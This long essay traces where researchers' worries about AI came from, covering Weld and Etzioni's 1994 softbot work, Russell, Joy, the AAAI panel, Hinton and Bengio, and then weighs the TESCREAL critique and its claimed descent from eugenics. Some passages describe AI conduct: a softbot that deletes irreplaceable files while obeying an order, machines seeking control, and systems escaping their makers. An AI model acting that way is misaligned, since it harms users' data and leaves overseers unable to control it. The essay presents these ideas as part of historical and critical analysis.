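Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, computer scientists at the University of Washington, worked on "softbots", programs that carry out a user's orders on a computer. In *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), they imagined a softbot that is told to bring disk use below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody has backed up. In their other example, a robot fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. Both machines do what they were told, and the harm comes from something the user did not think to mention.

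They took their title from Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being, and they tried to turn part of the rule into something a planning program could check. Such a program searches for a series of actions that will reach a goal. Weld and Etzioni gave it a new kind of instruction, *dont-disturb(C)*, where *C* is a condition such as "this file is either on tape or still on the disk". If *W*₀ is the state of the world when the agent gets its order, and *Wⱼ* is the state after its *j*th action, a plan obeys the instruction when:

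- if *C* is true of something in *W*₀, it is also true of that thing in *Wⱼ*, for every *j*.

The agent must not cause new violations, but it need not repair existing ones. The instructions can therefore never contradict one another, because an agent that changes nothing obeys them all.

Before adding an action to its plan, the program checks the action's effects against every instruction. Deleting a paper that is not on tape would break the rule above, so the program must either copy the paper to tape first or find another way to free space. If there is no safe way, it refuses the order. A weaker instruction, *restore*, requires the program to tidy up afterward, for example by recompressing files it had to open, but the user's order takes priority over tidying up.

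Weld and Etzioni have none of the four links. They cited research on planning, Asimov's 1942 story and an article on software safety by Nancy Leveson, but not Moravec, Drexler or Vinge. The Office of Naval Research, the National Science Foundation and their own university paid for the work. Other mainstream researchers also took Asimov seriously. *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993), published in *IEEE Computer*, considered what the laws implied for information technology. *Revisiting Asimov's First Law* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2001), presented at a workshop on software agents, answered Weld and Etzioni's "call to arms".

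They worried about something much closer to Wiener's bottle factory than to Good's intelligence explosion. Their agent is far less capable than its user, does not improve itself and never resists an instruction. They assumed that it knows everything relevant about its world, that nothing else changes that world, and that its actions have predictable effects. They thought relaxing these assumptions was the most important problem they had left open. They also had a practical motive, since they expected society to reject autonomous agents unless somebody could make them safe. Etzioni's later rules for AI, as Robohub lists them, begin with a rule about responsibility, that a system must be subject to all the laws that apply to its human operator.

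### Russell and the novel

Stuart Russell came to his question through a different kind of fiction. In *Human Compatible*, he recalls reading David Lodge's *Small World* just after moving to Berkeley, because his parents had sold their house in Birmingham to Lodge. In the novel, a young literary theorist asks a panel of eminent critics what would follow if everyone agreed with them, and the question throws them into confusion. Russell thought someone could ask the leaders of AI, "What if you succeed?" They had always wanted to build machines at least as intelligent as people, but had given almost no thought to what would happen next.

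A few years later Russell put the question into the textbook he was writing with Peter Norvig. The first edition (1995) ended with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?", which allowed for good and bad outcomes and reached no firm conclusion. In *Defining Intelligence*, a later talk for Edge, he remembered the picture in 1994 as "fairly balanced". The benefits could be enormous, and the drawbacks included mass unemployment and the question of control.

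Later editions of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* are less independent of transhumanist circles. Russell writes that by the third edition, in 2010, many people had begun to consider that superhuman AI might be a bad thing, but that they were "mostly outsiders rather than mainstream AI researchers". By then he and Norvig were summarising Yudkowsky's case for Friendly AI. The fourth edition has a section on the risks and benefits of AI in its first chapter.

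By 2013 Russell was convinced that this was possibly the most important question facing humanity. *The Future of AI*, his slides for a panel at that year's main international AI conference, gave some of his reasons: researchers believed that only ingenuity and physics limited them, progress was accelerating, companies and armies were racing, and a "roadmap" might soon exist. He then quoted Good's line about the last invention. That November, by his account, he tested his ideas in public for the first time, before a general audience at an art gallery in south London. He asked his listeners to imagine a message from a superior alien civilisation saying it would arrive in thirty to fifty years. He thought people would panic, yet they had hardly reacted to the expected arrival of superintelligent AI.

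As far as anyone can tell, Russell therefore reached the question independently, but his conviction was only partly independent. Moravec's books were well known in AI, so Russell may have come across the idea of machine successors before 1995, but nothing suggests it led him to the question. Open Philanthropy helped fund his Berkeley centre, but only three years after he had made up his mind.

In an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Russell argues that giving machines fixed objectives will become less and less workable because people find it hard to specify those objectives "completely and correctly". He expects this to cause trouble in ordinary applications, whether or not general-purpose AI arrives soon, so his worry does not depend on an intelligence explosion. A more capable machine makes the trouble worse because it pursues the wrong objective more effectively.

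### Joy and Kurzweil

Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, depended on the transhumanists more than any other critic of technology discussed here, and he was open about it. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) dated the start of his unease to the day in autumn 1998 when he met Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar at a technology conference. Kurzweil was telling the philosopher John Searle that people would become robots or fuse with them. Joy had heard such talk before and thought of it as science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil as an inventor.

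Kurzweil gave Joy part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The passage that troubled Joy most described people depending on machines so heavily that turning them off "would amount to suicide". He turned the page and found that Kurzweil was quoting Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had gravely injured one of Joy's friends. Joy then read Moravec's book *Robot*, in which robot industries in a completely free market make matter, energy and space too expensive for humans. He also drew on Drexler for the dangers of nanotechnology and on the philosopher John Leslie for an estimate that the risk of human extinction was at least 30%. Joy had already spoken at the Foresight Institute's first nanotechnology conference in 1989.

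But these ideas alone had not alarmed Joy. He had read Asimov as a boy, and when he first read Drexler in the mid-1980s, the prospect of so much progress gave him "a sense of calm". Physicists later persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work for a long time. He changed his mind in the summer of 1999, when the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular-scale electronics had become practical. Joy concluded that by 2030 people could build computers a million times as powerful as the personal computers of the day. Because he had struggled throughout his career to make software reliable, he thought it "more than likely" that this future would turn out worse than its enthusiasts imagined.

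Joy worried less about machine intelligence than about self-replication. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, robots, engineered organisms and nanoscale machines might reproduce themselves, and a small group could release them without a large factory or rare materials. He wanted people to relinquish certain technologies and some kinds of knowledge, following the model of America's decision to abandon biological weapons. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that the technologies were inevitable and recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. Joy took his forecast from Kurzweil, but he judged the risks for himself and disagreed with Kurzweil about what to do.

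### A panel that heard the argument and rejected it

In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society in America, took up the question. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, commissioned a panel of 25 researchers to study the long-term future of AI. Etzioni was a member, as was Milind Tambe, who had answered the "call to arms". When AAAI described the panel's task, it cited Good's "intelligence explosion", Vinge's writings on the "singularity", popular films about machines out of control, and public anxiety. The panel was therefore responding to an existing argument and did not reach it independently.

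The panel's members met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had discussed the safety of recombinant DNA in 1975. The panel's two chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), noted an important difference in their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. The biologists had faced sudden advances and recently paused their research, while AI researchers openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing.

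Most of the panel doubted that an intelligence explosion, a singularity or a large-scale loss of control would happen, and suggested telling people outside the field how unlikely such outcomes were. But they agreed that more research on "understanding and verifying the range of behaviors" of complex systems would be valuable, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that researchers could estimate its likelihood. Members also discussed problems with AI systems that people could already imagine building, including who would be liable for a machine's unforeseen actions and whether criminals might build malware that learned about its victims.

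The two chairs developed the panel's work differently. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) proposed a continuing programme at Stanford. He listed loss of control among its topics and wrote that anxieties needed attention "even if they are unwarranted". But he expected that the harm from delays in bringing useful AI into hospitals and transport would continue to outweigh the concerns raised about AI.

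Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, reported a larger change in *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides he wrote about five years after the panel met. He recalled that the panel's members had found the warnings alarmist, partly because they came from outside AI. He wrote that a good fraction of AI researchers had since come to think differently, mainly because computers were starting to see and hear. Earlier programs for planning and reasoning had relied on people to supply a description of the world. Once machines could perceive it themselves, researchers could use decades of existing techniques in real settings.

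Selman's reason came from inside the field, but some of his vocabulary came from outside it. He recommended "Friendly AI by design" and put Russell's name beside the phrase, though it was Yudkowsky's. He also credited Moravec with the hypothesis that progress would follow from more powerful hardware. His later view depends partly on the transhumanists. The panel's question also depended on them, but its members used their own judgement to answer no.

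### Zhou, Hinton and Bengio

In a 2018 essay, Zhou Zhihua, a prominent machine-learning researcher at Nanjing University, argued that serious researchers should not try to build "strong AI", a machine with a mind of its own, even if they could. He thought mainstream research was not heading there anyway. He objected to making such a being at all, however fast it would improve. Although he worked in China, he may have encountered the debate in California and Oxford, since Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was already available in Chinese, and by 2017 Chinese headlines were regularly repeating Stephen Hawking's predictions of human extinction. It is unclear how much either influenced Zhou, so his view is best classed as partly dependent on that debate.

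Geoffrey Hinton, who did much to develop modern neural networks, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said he had expected machines more intelligent than people to be thirty to fifty years away, or more, and no longer believed it. For decades he had assumed that neural networks would improve as they became more like the brain, but language models made him suspect that the networks had some advantages over it. They had perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a brain, yet stored far more knowledge than any one person has. Many identical copies of a network can also learn from different data and share what each has learned, which brains cannot do.

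Hinton reached the worry only partly on his own. His argument, unlike Good's, starts from how existing machines learn, and would hold even if they never designed a successor. But he then added a point that the transhumanists and Bostrom had made long before, that gaining more control would help a machine achieve almost any goal. Hinton had discussed superintelligence with Bostrom by 2015, when he still thought it was many decades away.

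Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, explained why he had changed his mind in essays and in testimony to the US Senate in 2023. ChatGPT and its successors had led him to cut his estimate of the time until human-level AI from decades or even centuries to between a few years and a few decades. He also wrote that researchers find it hard to accept that their life's work might be dangerous, and he thought this had kept him from taking the arguments seriously earlier. He worried about people who might deliberately build a destructive system and about systems that escaped their makers' control.

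Bengio had certainly met the argument. In an endorsement printed in Russell's *Human Compatible*, he called machines that do what people ask "but not what we really intend" a fundamental challenge for humanity. The endorsement is undated, but he probably wrote it for the first edition of 2019. He too got the worry partly from someone else, in his case Russell, a fellow computer scientist.

| Case | Known links | Grade | Main fear |
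|---|---|---|---|
| Weld and Etzioni, 1994 | None | Independent | An agent does harm while obeying an order |
| Russell, 1995 | None known | Independent, though he had only a question | Unemployment and loss of control |
| Russell, 2013 | Knew Yudkowsky's argument; quoted Good | Partly dependent | Machines pursue objectives that people specified badly |
| Joy, 2000 | Cited Kurzweil, Moravec and Drexler; knew Kurzweil | Dependent | Technologies that copy themselves |
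| AAAI panel, 2008–2009 | Good and Vinge named in its task | Dependent for the question, with a sceptical answer | Unexpected behaviour, liability and criminal use |
| Zhou, 2018 | None known, but the argument was already circulating in China | Partly dependent | Building a machine with its own mind |
| Hinton, 2023 | Had discussed the subject with Bostrom | Partly dependent | Digital networks learn and share knowledge better than brains |
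| Bengio, 2023 | Read Russell | Partly dependent | Misuse, and systems that escape control |

The more independent researchers were of transhumanist circles, the less their worry resembled the one Yudkowsky and Bostrom made famous. Weld and Etzioni, who had no known links to those circles, wrote about a program for managing files. Everyone in the table who feared machines far more capable than people had encountered, or may have encountered, the transhumanists' arguments.

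### Can experts in 2023 still count?

By 2023 everyone who followed AI had been exposed to the argument. Bostrom's book had been a bestseller, and institutes with large donors had spent years recruiting students. Critics can fairly object that Hinton and Bengio were the latest people to hear the argument, so their support does not give it a second origin.

Their supporters can reply that judging an argument is different from inventing it. A mathematician who checks another's proof adds something even if she would never have thought of it herself. The timing also suggests that researchers didn't simply absorb the worry from those around them. The AAAI panel knew about Good and Vinge in 2009 and was unconvinced, and Hinton had known the argument for years before he found it urgent. He, Selman and Bengio all said they changed their minds because of what the machines could now do, a subject they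 understood better than most of the people who had warned them.

The reply is stronger for some parts of the argument than for others. Hinton's expertise gives him good grounds for comparing how networks and brains learn. It gives him much less authority on whether a superhuman machine would seek power or whether governments could contain it, and on those questions he relied on reasoning that others had already worked out. The timing doesn't settle the matter either, because institutes, donors and public attention grew in the same years as the technology. A researcher in 2023 had seen more capable machines than the panel had, but also had many more colleagues who were already worried.

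Experts also disagree. LeCun, who had the same training and won the same prize, heard the same arguments and rejected them.

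## Do Silicon Valley's AI movements form one ideology?

In May 2023, when Bengio wrote about "rogue AI" and cited Bostrom, Timnit Gebru wrote on Twitter that he had "decided to FULLY align himself with the #TESCREAL bundle", according to the news site People of Color in Tech (2023). Bengio attributed his worry to ChatGPT and its successors, but Gebru thought it belonged to an ideology shared by many people who want AI sooner. If she is right, the alarmists and enthusiasts who argue in public agree about most things.

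### What Gebru and Torres claim

Gebru and Torres published "The TESCREAL bundle" in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. Torres had explained the acronym to general readers in June 2023, in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. The paper is mainly about the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do practically any intellectual task. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, asks how AGI became a dominant goal in AI and what motivates people to pursue it.

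Gebru and Torres argue that a cluster of overlapping movements motivated the race to create artificial general intelligence. In a public conversation published by Truthdig, *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres gave the example of Bostrom, who has ties to all seven movements and whose institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Gebru and Torres had to list so many affiliations for each person that their drafts became unmanageable, so Torres proposed the acronym TESCREAL.

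*The TESCREAL Bundle*, as summarized by Jaiswal (2025), draws on the writings of leading figures, journalists' reports on projects and funding, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. It argues that the movements descend from transhumanism, and through it from eugenics. It also finds that they share discriminatory attitudes and rich supporters, among them Jaan Tallinn, Peter Thiel and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who funds Open Philanthropy. Above all, it says, the movements share a hope that people will re-engineer themselves, escape death and fill space with trillions of posthumans, and superintelligent AGI would be the most direct way to achieve this.

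The paper treats AI safety as part of this drive. Gebru and Torres contend that companies building AGI can call themselves safety organisations while they release harmful products and avoid responsibility for them. They also argue on engineering grounds that nobody can design adequate tests for a system meant to do everything, because nobody can specify what it should and should not do. The soundness of this engineering argument does not depend on their account of the ideology, which matters only to their explanation of why people build such systems anyway.

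In Torres's account, the bundle is half of the explanation for the AI race, and the other half is Microsoft's and Google's pursuit of profit. The two are difficult to separate. Tallinn's early investment in DeepMind and the longtermist worries around OpenAI's founding support Torres's account of how the race began. But Meta announced in 2024 that it too was trying to build general intelligence, when its chief AI scientist was LeCun, who dismissed fears of extinction. Competition would be enough to explain that decision. Torres could plausibly reply that Meta was pursuing a goal that others had set, but then the bundle explains the start of the race much better than its continuation.

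### Do fear and haste have a common root?

Torres divides the bundle's members into "doomers", who expect AGI to kill everyone unless somebody stops it, and accelerationists, who think this is unlikely. In the conversation with Gebru, Torres said that the two camps want nearly the same future and differ mainly in how likely they think that outcome is. DAIR's page quotes Torres calling their visions "more or less identical".

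The logic is sound but limited. Suppose two people both think a posthuman civilisation would be worth almost any sacrifice, but one puts the chance that AGI kills everyone at 1 per cent and the other at 90 per cent. The first will want to hurry and the second will want to stop, although they have the same goal. But a third person, who has no interest in posthumans and just wants her children to live, will also want to stop if she accepts the 90 per cent estimate. So nobody can infer a person's hopes for the distant future from their fear of AI.

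Yudkowsky is the strongest example of a common root for these movements, because he went from wanting to speed up AI to urging caution without giving up the future he had wanted as an Extropian. Torres quotes his answer to a question about how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI. Yudkowsky said that enough people should survive to rebuild, because then "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday".

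The case for including accelerationists in the bundle relies heavily on Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who for a while described himself on his Twitter profile as a "TESCREAList", next to the word "accelerationist". Torres takes this as evidence that both camps belong to the bundle. Andreessen does write hopefully about enhanced intelligence and interstellar travel. But he may have been mocking his critics by adopting their insult, and his October 2023 manifesto lists "existential risk" among the ideas he opposes. When R. U. Sirius asked whether anybody else had embraced the term, Torres answered "No, not really" (Sirius 2023, *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*).

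Others have found a shared outlook without relying on the acronym. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) uses the term "transformationalists" for experts who disagree about when AGI will come and whether it will be good, but who all treat it as approaching and urgent. It traces their assumptions about exponential progress to the Singularitarians. This claim is more modest than Torres's because it concerns what people expect, not what they want.

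*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) treats the stories of salvation and doom as a single narrative that makes AGI look unavoidable, and argues that this helps a few companies keep control of it. But it carelessly groups Bostrom, Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and Hinton as "cyberlibertarians" who warn about AGI, although Kurzweil is best known for his optimism and Hinton wants governments to make companies spend far more on safety. It also claims that the narrative strengthens calls for unregulated progress. It may have that effect on some investors, but Yudkowsky uses the story of doom to argue for an international treaty that would stop development.

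Silva and Oduro suggest that the threat of apocalypse spurs members of the bundle to build AGI before anyone else does. This fits the histories of OpenAI and Anthropic fairly well. OpenAI's founders worried in 2015 about leaving the technology to Google, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety. The explanation doesn't fit those who want everyone to stop building AGI.

### Older and newer critiques

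Critics had described Silicon Valley as the home of a single ideology long before ChatGPT. In 1995 the London media theorists Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron published "The Californian Ideology", an essay on the enthusiasm for the internet that magazines such as *Wired* were spreading. They thought this enthusiasm combined the hippies' love of personal freedom with the yuppies' business ambitions. One side hoped computers would create an electronic meeting place where everybody could speak, and the other hoped for a perfect electronic market. Because both believed technology would bring freedom by itself, they never had to choose between them. Barbrook and Cameron objected that public money had paid for much of the technology and that many poor Californians got nothing from it.

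Barbrook and Cameron's argument closely resembles the TESCREAL argument. In both, two apparently opposed groups share a belief that technology will deliver a better world, and the critics say this belief hides questions about power and race. Barbrook and Cameron even described the search for artificial intelligence as a wish for a strong and loyal slave. Their essay fits Yudkowsky's plan of 1999 and 2000, which involved Silicon Valley millionaires and advised evading regulators, and it also fits Andreessen. But it explains little about people who think the technology will kill them and want governments to forbid it.

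The political theorist Apolline Taillandier has studied how transhumanists' visions of the future changed over time, a shift reflected in the title of her 2021 essay "From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat". The Extropians of the early 1990s mostly wrote about individual freedom and growth without limits, while Bostrom's generation gave far more attention to catastrophe. Sirius, who edited Humanity+'s magazine around 2008, remembers that people then talked mainly about living longer, and that he seldom met the idea that trillions of future people should outweigh those now alive. Torres agreed, and dated the shift to the 2000s, when members of the community realised how large the future might be. So transhumanism and longtermism share a history, but many transhumanists never became longtermists.

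In "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues examined four activities of the present community: career advice and online forums, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that these activities reinforce one another. A student might get career advice from an effective altruist organisation, read forecasts by people in the same network, enter a contest funded by the network's donors, and then find a job at a laboratory its members helped to start. The paper appeared in the same issue of *First Monday* as the TESCREAL paper. That issue was not neutral, as its editors wrote in their introduction that the wealth and ideology of "a small cohort of industrialists" seemed to limit what computer scientists could publish, according to Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*.

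How people enter AI safety and who pays them is better evidence about the field than the TESCREAL paper offers, because anyone can check it. It also depends less on members agreeing with each other, since someone can pass through every stage of entry and care only about preventing a disaster in the next twenty years. Ahmed and her colleagues name effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk as the field's foundations, and their case doesn't depend on Extropianism or cosmism.

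Adam Becker, a science writer with a doctorate in astrophysics, questions in *More Everything Forever* (2025) whether the future these movements hope for is possible. He criticizes plans to settle Mars and predictions of a singularity and superintelligence. In his view, these ideas appeal to technology billionaires because they turn every problem into a technical one, justify endless growth and promise an escape from death. His case is strongest on Mars, where radiation and poisonous soil are well-documented obstacles. No comparable physical facts rule out very capable AI, so a reader can accept his argument about Mars and reject the one about superintelligence. AI could be dangerous even if many of the billionaires' hopes are fantasies.

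### The replies

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in the magazine *Asterisk*, Ozy Brennan concedes that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share some basic assumptions, though they want opposite things from governments. Brennan thinks both assume that human minds aren't special, that the world will soon become very strange, and that humanity's descendants should spread through space. Republicans and Democrats similarly share a belief in elections and free speech, which a medieval peasant would notice at once. The acronym can help outsiders see assumptions that insiders no longer notice.

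Brennan objects that Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of everyone in it. Some effective altruists worry about AI and reject transhumanism. Others spend their careers preventing pandemics and give a fifth of their salary for malaria nets. Brennan describes people getting off "the crazy train" at different stops, usually without being able to explain why they chose theirs.

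This criticism is partly unfair to Gebru and Torres, who acknowledge that many people working on AGI don't subscribe to the bundle. Torres is less careful elsewhere, describing "the TESCREAL worldview" as the backdrop to the whole debate about AI. Brennan also overstates Torres's position by calling it a complete rejection of technological progress. Torres has called for a halt to innovation, but told Sirius that editing inherited genes to prevent terrible diseases could be acceptable in some circumstances.

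Torres and Brennan disagree more deeply about whether longtermism produces the fear of AI. Torres thinks longtermism is a major reason for the fear, because longtermists count the loss of trillions of possible people as worse than eight billion deaths. Brennan answers that people who fear AI generally expect the catastrophe within decades, when it would kill people now living. Anyone who believed that would be alarmed without considering the distant future. Brennan is right that people can fear AI without being longtermists, but Yudkowsky's remark about reaching the stars shows that longtermism can still affect what a person would sacrifice to avoid the danger.

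James Hughes, a sociologist who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, defend futurism from the left. On the podcast Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), they discussed what is wrong with the acronym TESCREAL, the limits of "bourgeois futurism" and what might replace it. Hughes's book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) had proposed a democratic transhumanism, in which governments would regulate enhancements for safety and make them available to everyone. Left-wing futurism is older than Silicon Valley. In 1929 J. D. Bernal, a British crystallographer and communist, imagined people replacing their bodies with machinery and living in space.

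Torres accepts that Hughes is a democratic socialist, and that some transhumanists are anti-libertarian or Mormon, but considers them much less influential than Bostrom. Torres told Sirius that the acronym is meant partly "to gesture at the worst aspects" of these movements. That is a reasonable purpose for a political label, but examples chosen because they are the worst are not evidence that the movements as a whole share them.

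### Testing the bundle on particular people

The bundle should fit people who were in contact with these movements, whatever they concluded. It fits some of them much better than others.

| Person | In common with the bundle | Rejects or lacks | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Extropian hopes, Rationalism, fear of extinction | Haste, since the early 2000s | Close |
| Andreessen | Hopes for enhanced minds and space travel | Fear of extinction from AI | Partial |
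| Goertzel | Cosmism, the aim of building AGI | The claim that AGI would probably destroy humanity | Close, on the hopeful side |
| Hughes | Transhumanism | Libertarian politics | Partial |
| Karnofsky in 2012 | Effective altruism | The Singularity Institute's case about AI | Partial then, closer later |
| Joy | Kurzweil's forecasts | The wish to bring that future about | Poor |
| Bengio | Fear of losing control, a citation of Bostrom | Any known tie to transhumanist groups | Poor |

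Karnofsky's later career supports Gebru and Torres's view, since he moved from one part of the bundle towards another and brought a great deal of funding with him. Joy and Bengio are evidence against it, because both adopted an argument from people in the bundle without sharing those people's hopes.

Torres's article in Truthdig defines a TESCREAList in two ways, and whether these cases refute the claim depends on which definition is used. Near the beginning, a TESCREAList is someone who endorses most or all of the ideologies, but later it is anyone "linked to more than one" of them. Neither Joy nor Bengio meets the first definition. Joy probably meets the second because of his links to Kurzweil and the Foresight Institute, even though he called for relinquishment. The second definition is so broad that it would include a great many people, and meeting it reveals little about what they believe.

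Gebru and Torres also differ over what holds the bundle together. Torres calls transhumanism its backbone. Gebru said in their conversation that the "real" part of the acronym, meaning Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, doesn't have to be transhumanist, and that the common thread was maximising some kind of utility. Torres agreed that utilitarianism had been hugely influential, but said that a person can be a transhumanist, an effective altruist or even a longtermist without being a utilitarian. That leaves no doctrine that every member must hold. Torres compares the movements to neighbouring towns that have spread until nobody can see the borders. This may be the most accurate description, since it allows for members who are closely connected but hold different views.

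Survey evidence also suggests that the movements differ politically. The EA Survey, a regular questionnaire for effective altruists, has long found that most respondents are on the left or centre left and few are libertarians, whereas libertarianism was central to the Extropians. Respondents choose to take part, so the results may not represent all effective altruists, and the survey doesn't cover the rich donors who matter most to Torres's argument.

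Nobody has comparable figures for the people who run AI companies. Sirius asked Torres whether most owners and programmers in Silicon Valley would accept the whole bundle. He guessed that many would be transhumanists but few would care about trillions of future people. Torres thought he was probably right, and that many would not even use the word "transhumanism", but still had a "strong suspicion" that something like longtermism was "the water that these people swim in".

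## Does the line run back to eugenics?

In the most serious part of the TESCREAL argument, Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind much of the drive to build AGI come from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They add that the eugenicists' racism, classism and ableism are still widespread among people trying to build AGI, and that the systems these people build harm marginalised groups as a result. Some people on the political right also brought up eugenics in 2026, for different purposes.

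The history behind the charge has four steps:

1. Francis Galton, a cousin of Charles Darwin, founded eugenics in the late nineteenth century. The first wave of eugenicists wanted people with desirable traits to have more children, and people they called "unfit" to have fewer or none.
2. Julian Huxley, a biologist and eugenicist, turned the aim of improving humanity into transhumanism.
3. By the 1990s, genetic engineering had made it seem possible to improve people within a single generation. The transhumanists of that decade were a second wave of eugenics.
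4. AGI became the most ambitious way to pursue the same aim, by creating minds superior to any human's.

Members of the supposed second wave deny any connection with the prejudices of the first, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the paper. Torres argues separately, in Truthdig's *Longtermism and Eugenics*, that present-day longtermists have significant connections with people who have expressed racist, xenophobic, ableist or classist views. Descent from eugenics and shared prejudice need separate evidence, because a movement could have either without the other.

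### Huxley the eugenicist

Nobody disputes that Huxley was a eugenicist. He joined Britain's Eugenics Society in 1925, sat on its council from 1931 and was its president from 1959 to 1962, according to *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism* (Dunér, 2025). Ingrid Dunér, a historian of ideas at Lund University who worked from Huxley's papers, dates his use of "transhumanism" to February 1951, when he sketched what he called a new religion for the future. He thought humanity had become responsible for its own evolution, and that natural selection was too slow and haphazard to rely on.

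Eugenics was part of Huxley's programme until the end of his life. He proposed artificial insemination by selected donors, and continued to argue for discouraging people he considered "genetically defective" from having children. According to an article by the theologian Oliver Dürr for the University of Fribourg, Huxley told a symposium in 1962 that civilisation was becoming "dysgenic". By this he meant that people with worse genes were having more of the children.

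The first two steps of the argument, from Galton to Huxley's transhumanism, are sound. Natasha Vita-More, a leading transhumanist, thinks critics have misunderstood Huxley, and that his transhumanism was about creating a better environment for people. But Dunér shows that Huxley also wanted to change human biology, and imagined superhumans and perhaps even a new species.

### From Huxley to *Extropy*

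An essay excerpted in Mad in America's *The Sinister Return of Eugenics in the Age of Big Tech* claims "a direct line" from early eugenics to present-day transhumanism and presents Huxley as the clearest case. Such a claim about Turing or Wiener required evidence that later people had read them, and a claim about Huxley should require the same.

Max More, who co-founded *Extropy*, says that he first used "transhumanism" in its modern sense in 1990, and that Huxley's use of the word came to light only years later. Dunér found several routes by which Huxley's ideas could have reached More anyway.

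| Year | Book | Connection to Huxley | Connection to the Extropians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | D. S. Halacy, *Cyborg* | Adopted his idea of the "transhuman" | Read by FM-2030, a futurist who popularised the word |
| 1972 | Robert Ettinger, *Man into Superman* | Wrote of "transhumanity", but later could not remember where he had met the word | On More's list of books that embodied Extropian ideas |
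| 1985 | Albert Rosenfeld, *Prolongevity II* | Imagined a future with "Sir Julian Huxley's 'trans-humans'" | On More's list, and recommended by FM-2030 |
| 1989 | FM-2030, *Are You a Transhuman?* | Possibly indirect, through Halacy and Rosenfeld | More reviewed it favourably in *Extropy* |

In 1991, More published a glossary in the seventh issue of *Extropy* that credited "transhuman" to Huxley and "transhumanism" to More. In fact, Huxley had coined "transhumanism" but not "transhuman". By the tenth issue, in 1993, the credit to Huxley had disappeared, and the definition said that a transhuman was on the way to becoming "biologically, neurologically, and genetically posthuman". Dunér suggests that a link between this definition and Huxley might have been an uncomfortable reminder of eugenics, or that the Extropians did not realise Huxley had discussed such changes. The credit may also have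 been removed because somebody noticed the mistake.

More's account could still be true, because he may have known that Huxley was connected to the word "transhuman" without knowing about his essay on transhumanism. There is no sign that More had read Huxley's own work by 1990. Dunér notes that both men described life as a struggle against entropy and wanted "more life", but she warns that such resemblances do not establish influence.

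Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) did more to establish Huxley as a forerunner of transhumanism. Bostrom quoted a passage on transhumanism from the 1957 essay but attributed it to a book Huxley published in 1927, which suggests that he did not know Huxley's work well. More and Vita-More then left the essay out of their 2013 anthology, which contained more than forty others. More's magazine had named Huxley in 1991, so he was not simply a late addition. But the Extropians seem to have taken little from him except the word "transhumanism", and probably at second hand. Dunér herself thinks that the broader trends would have followed much the same course if he had never coined it.

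Ettinger, who also founded the cryonics movement, gives the critics better evidence. In *Man into Superman* he drew on the surgeon and eugenicist Alexis Carrel, and complained that the old believers in eugenics had expected gradual change. He thought genetic engineering would make change explosive and improve people who were already alive. This closely matches Gebru and Torres's description of the second wave, and Ettinger wrote it two decades before the 1990s. Max More recommended the book in *Extropy*. Unlike Huxley's essay, the book shows that a writer the Extropians read presented his own programme as an improvement on eugenics.

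Both sides also go back much further than the evidence allows. Ettinger began his history of transhumanism with Gilgamesh, the hero of a Mesopotamian epic who searches for eternal life. Torres's *A Short History of Eugenics*, published in Truthdig, begins with Plato. Both lists of predecessors were drawn up in retrospect, and neither Plato nor Gilgamesh is evidence of what anyone in California believed in 1990.

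### Choice and coercion

Transhumanists usually reply that eugenicists used coercion and they do not, which is an important difference. The Nazis sterilised more than 400,000 people by force, as Torres recounts, and California sterilised more than 20,000 under a law it repealed only in 1979, according to Dürr. The Extropians distrusted the state, and the first issue of *Extropy* favoured a free market over central planning. The *Transhumanist FAQ*, a statement of the movement's views, says that such history has left transhumanists "deeply suspicious of collectively orchestrated change". They want adults to be free to alter their own bodies, and often want parents to be free to choose their children's genes, whereas Huxley was more concerned with the future of the species.

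Critics answer that eugenics never relied on force alone. The historian Alison Bashford has shown that it also worked through liberal institutions and private decisions. By 1926, Huxley himself had protested that the popular idea of "eugenic policemen" was a travesty. The historian Diane Paul points out that free choices can add up to a collective result. If most parents screened out the same disability, for example, fewer people would have it, and those who did might find society less willing to accommodate them. The sociologist Troy Duster has called this a "backdoor to eugenics".

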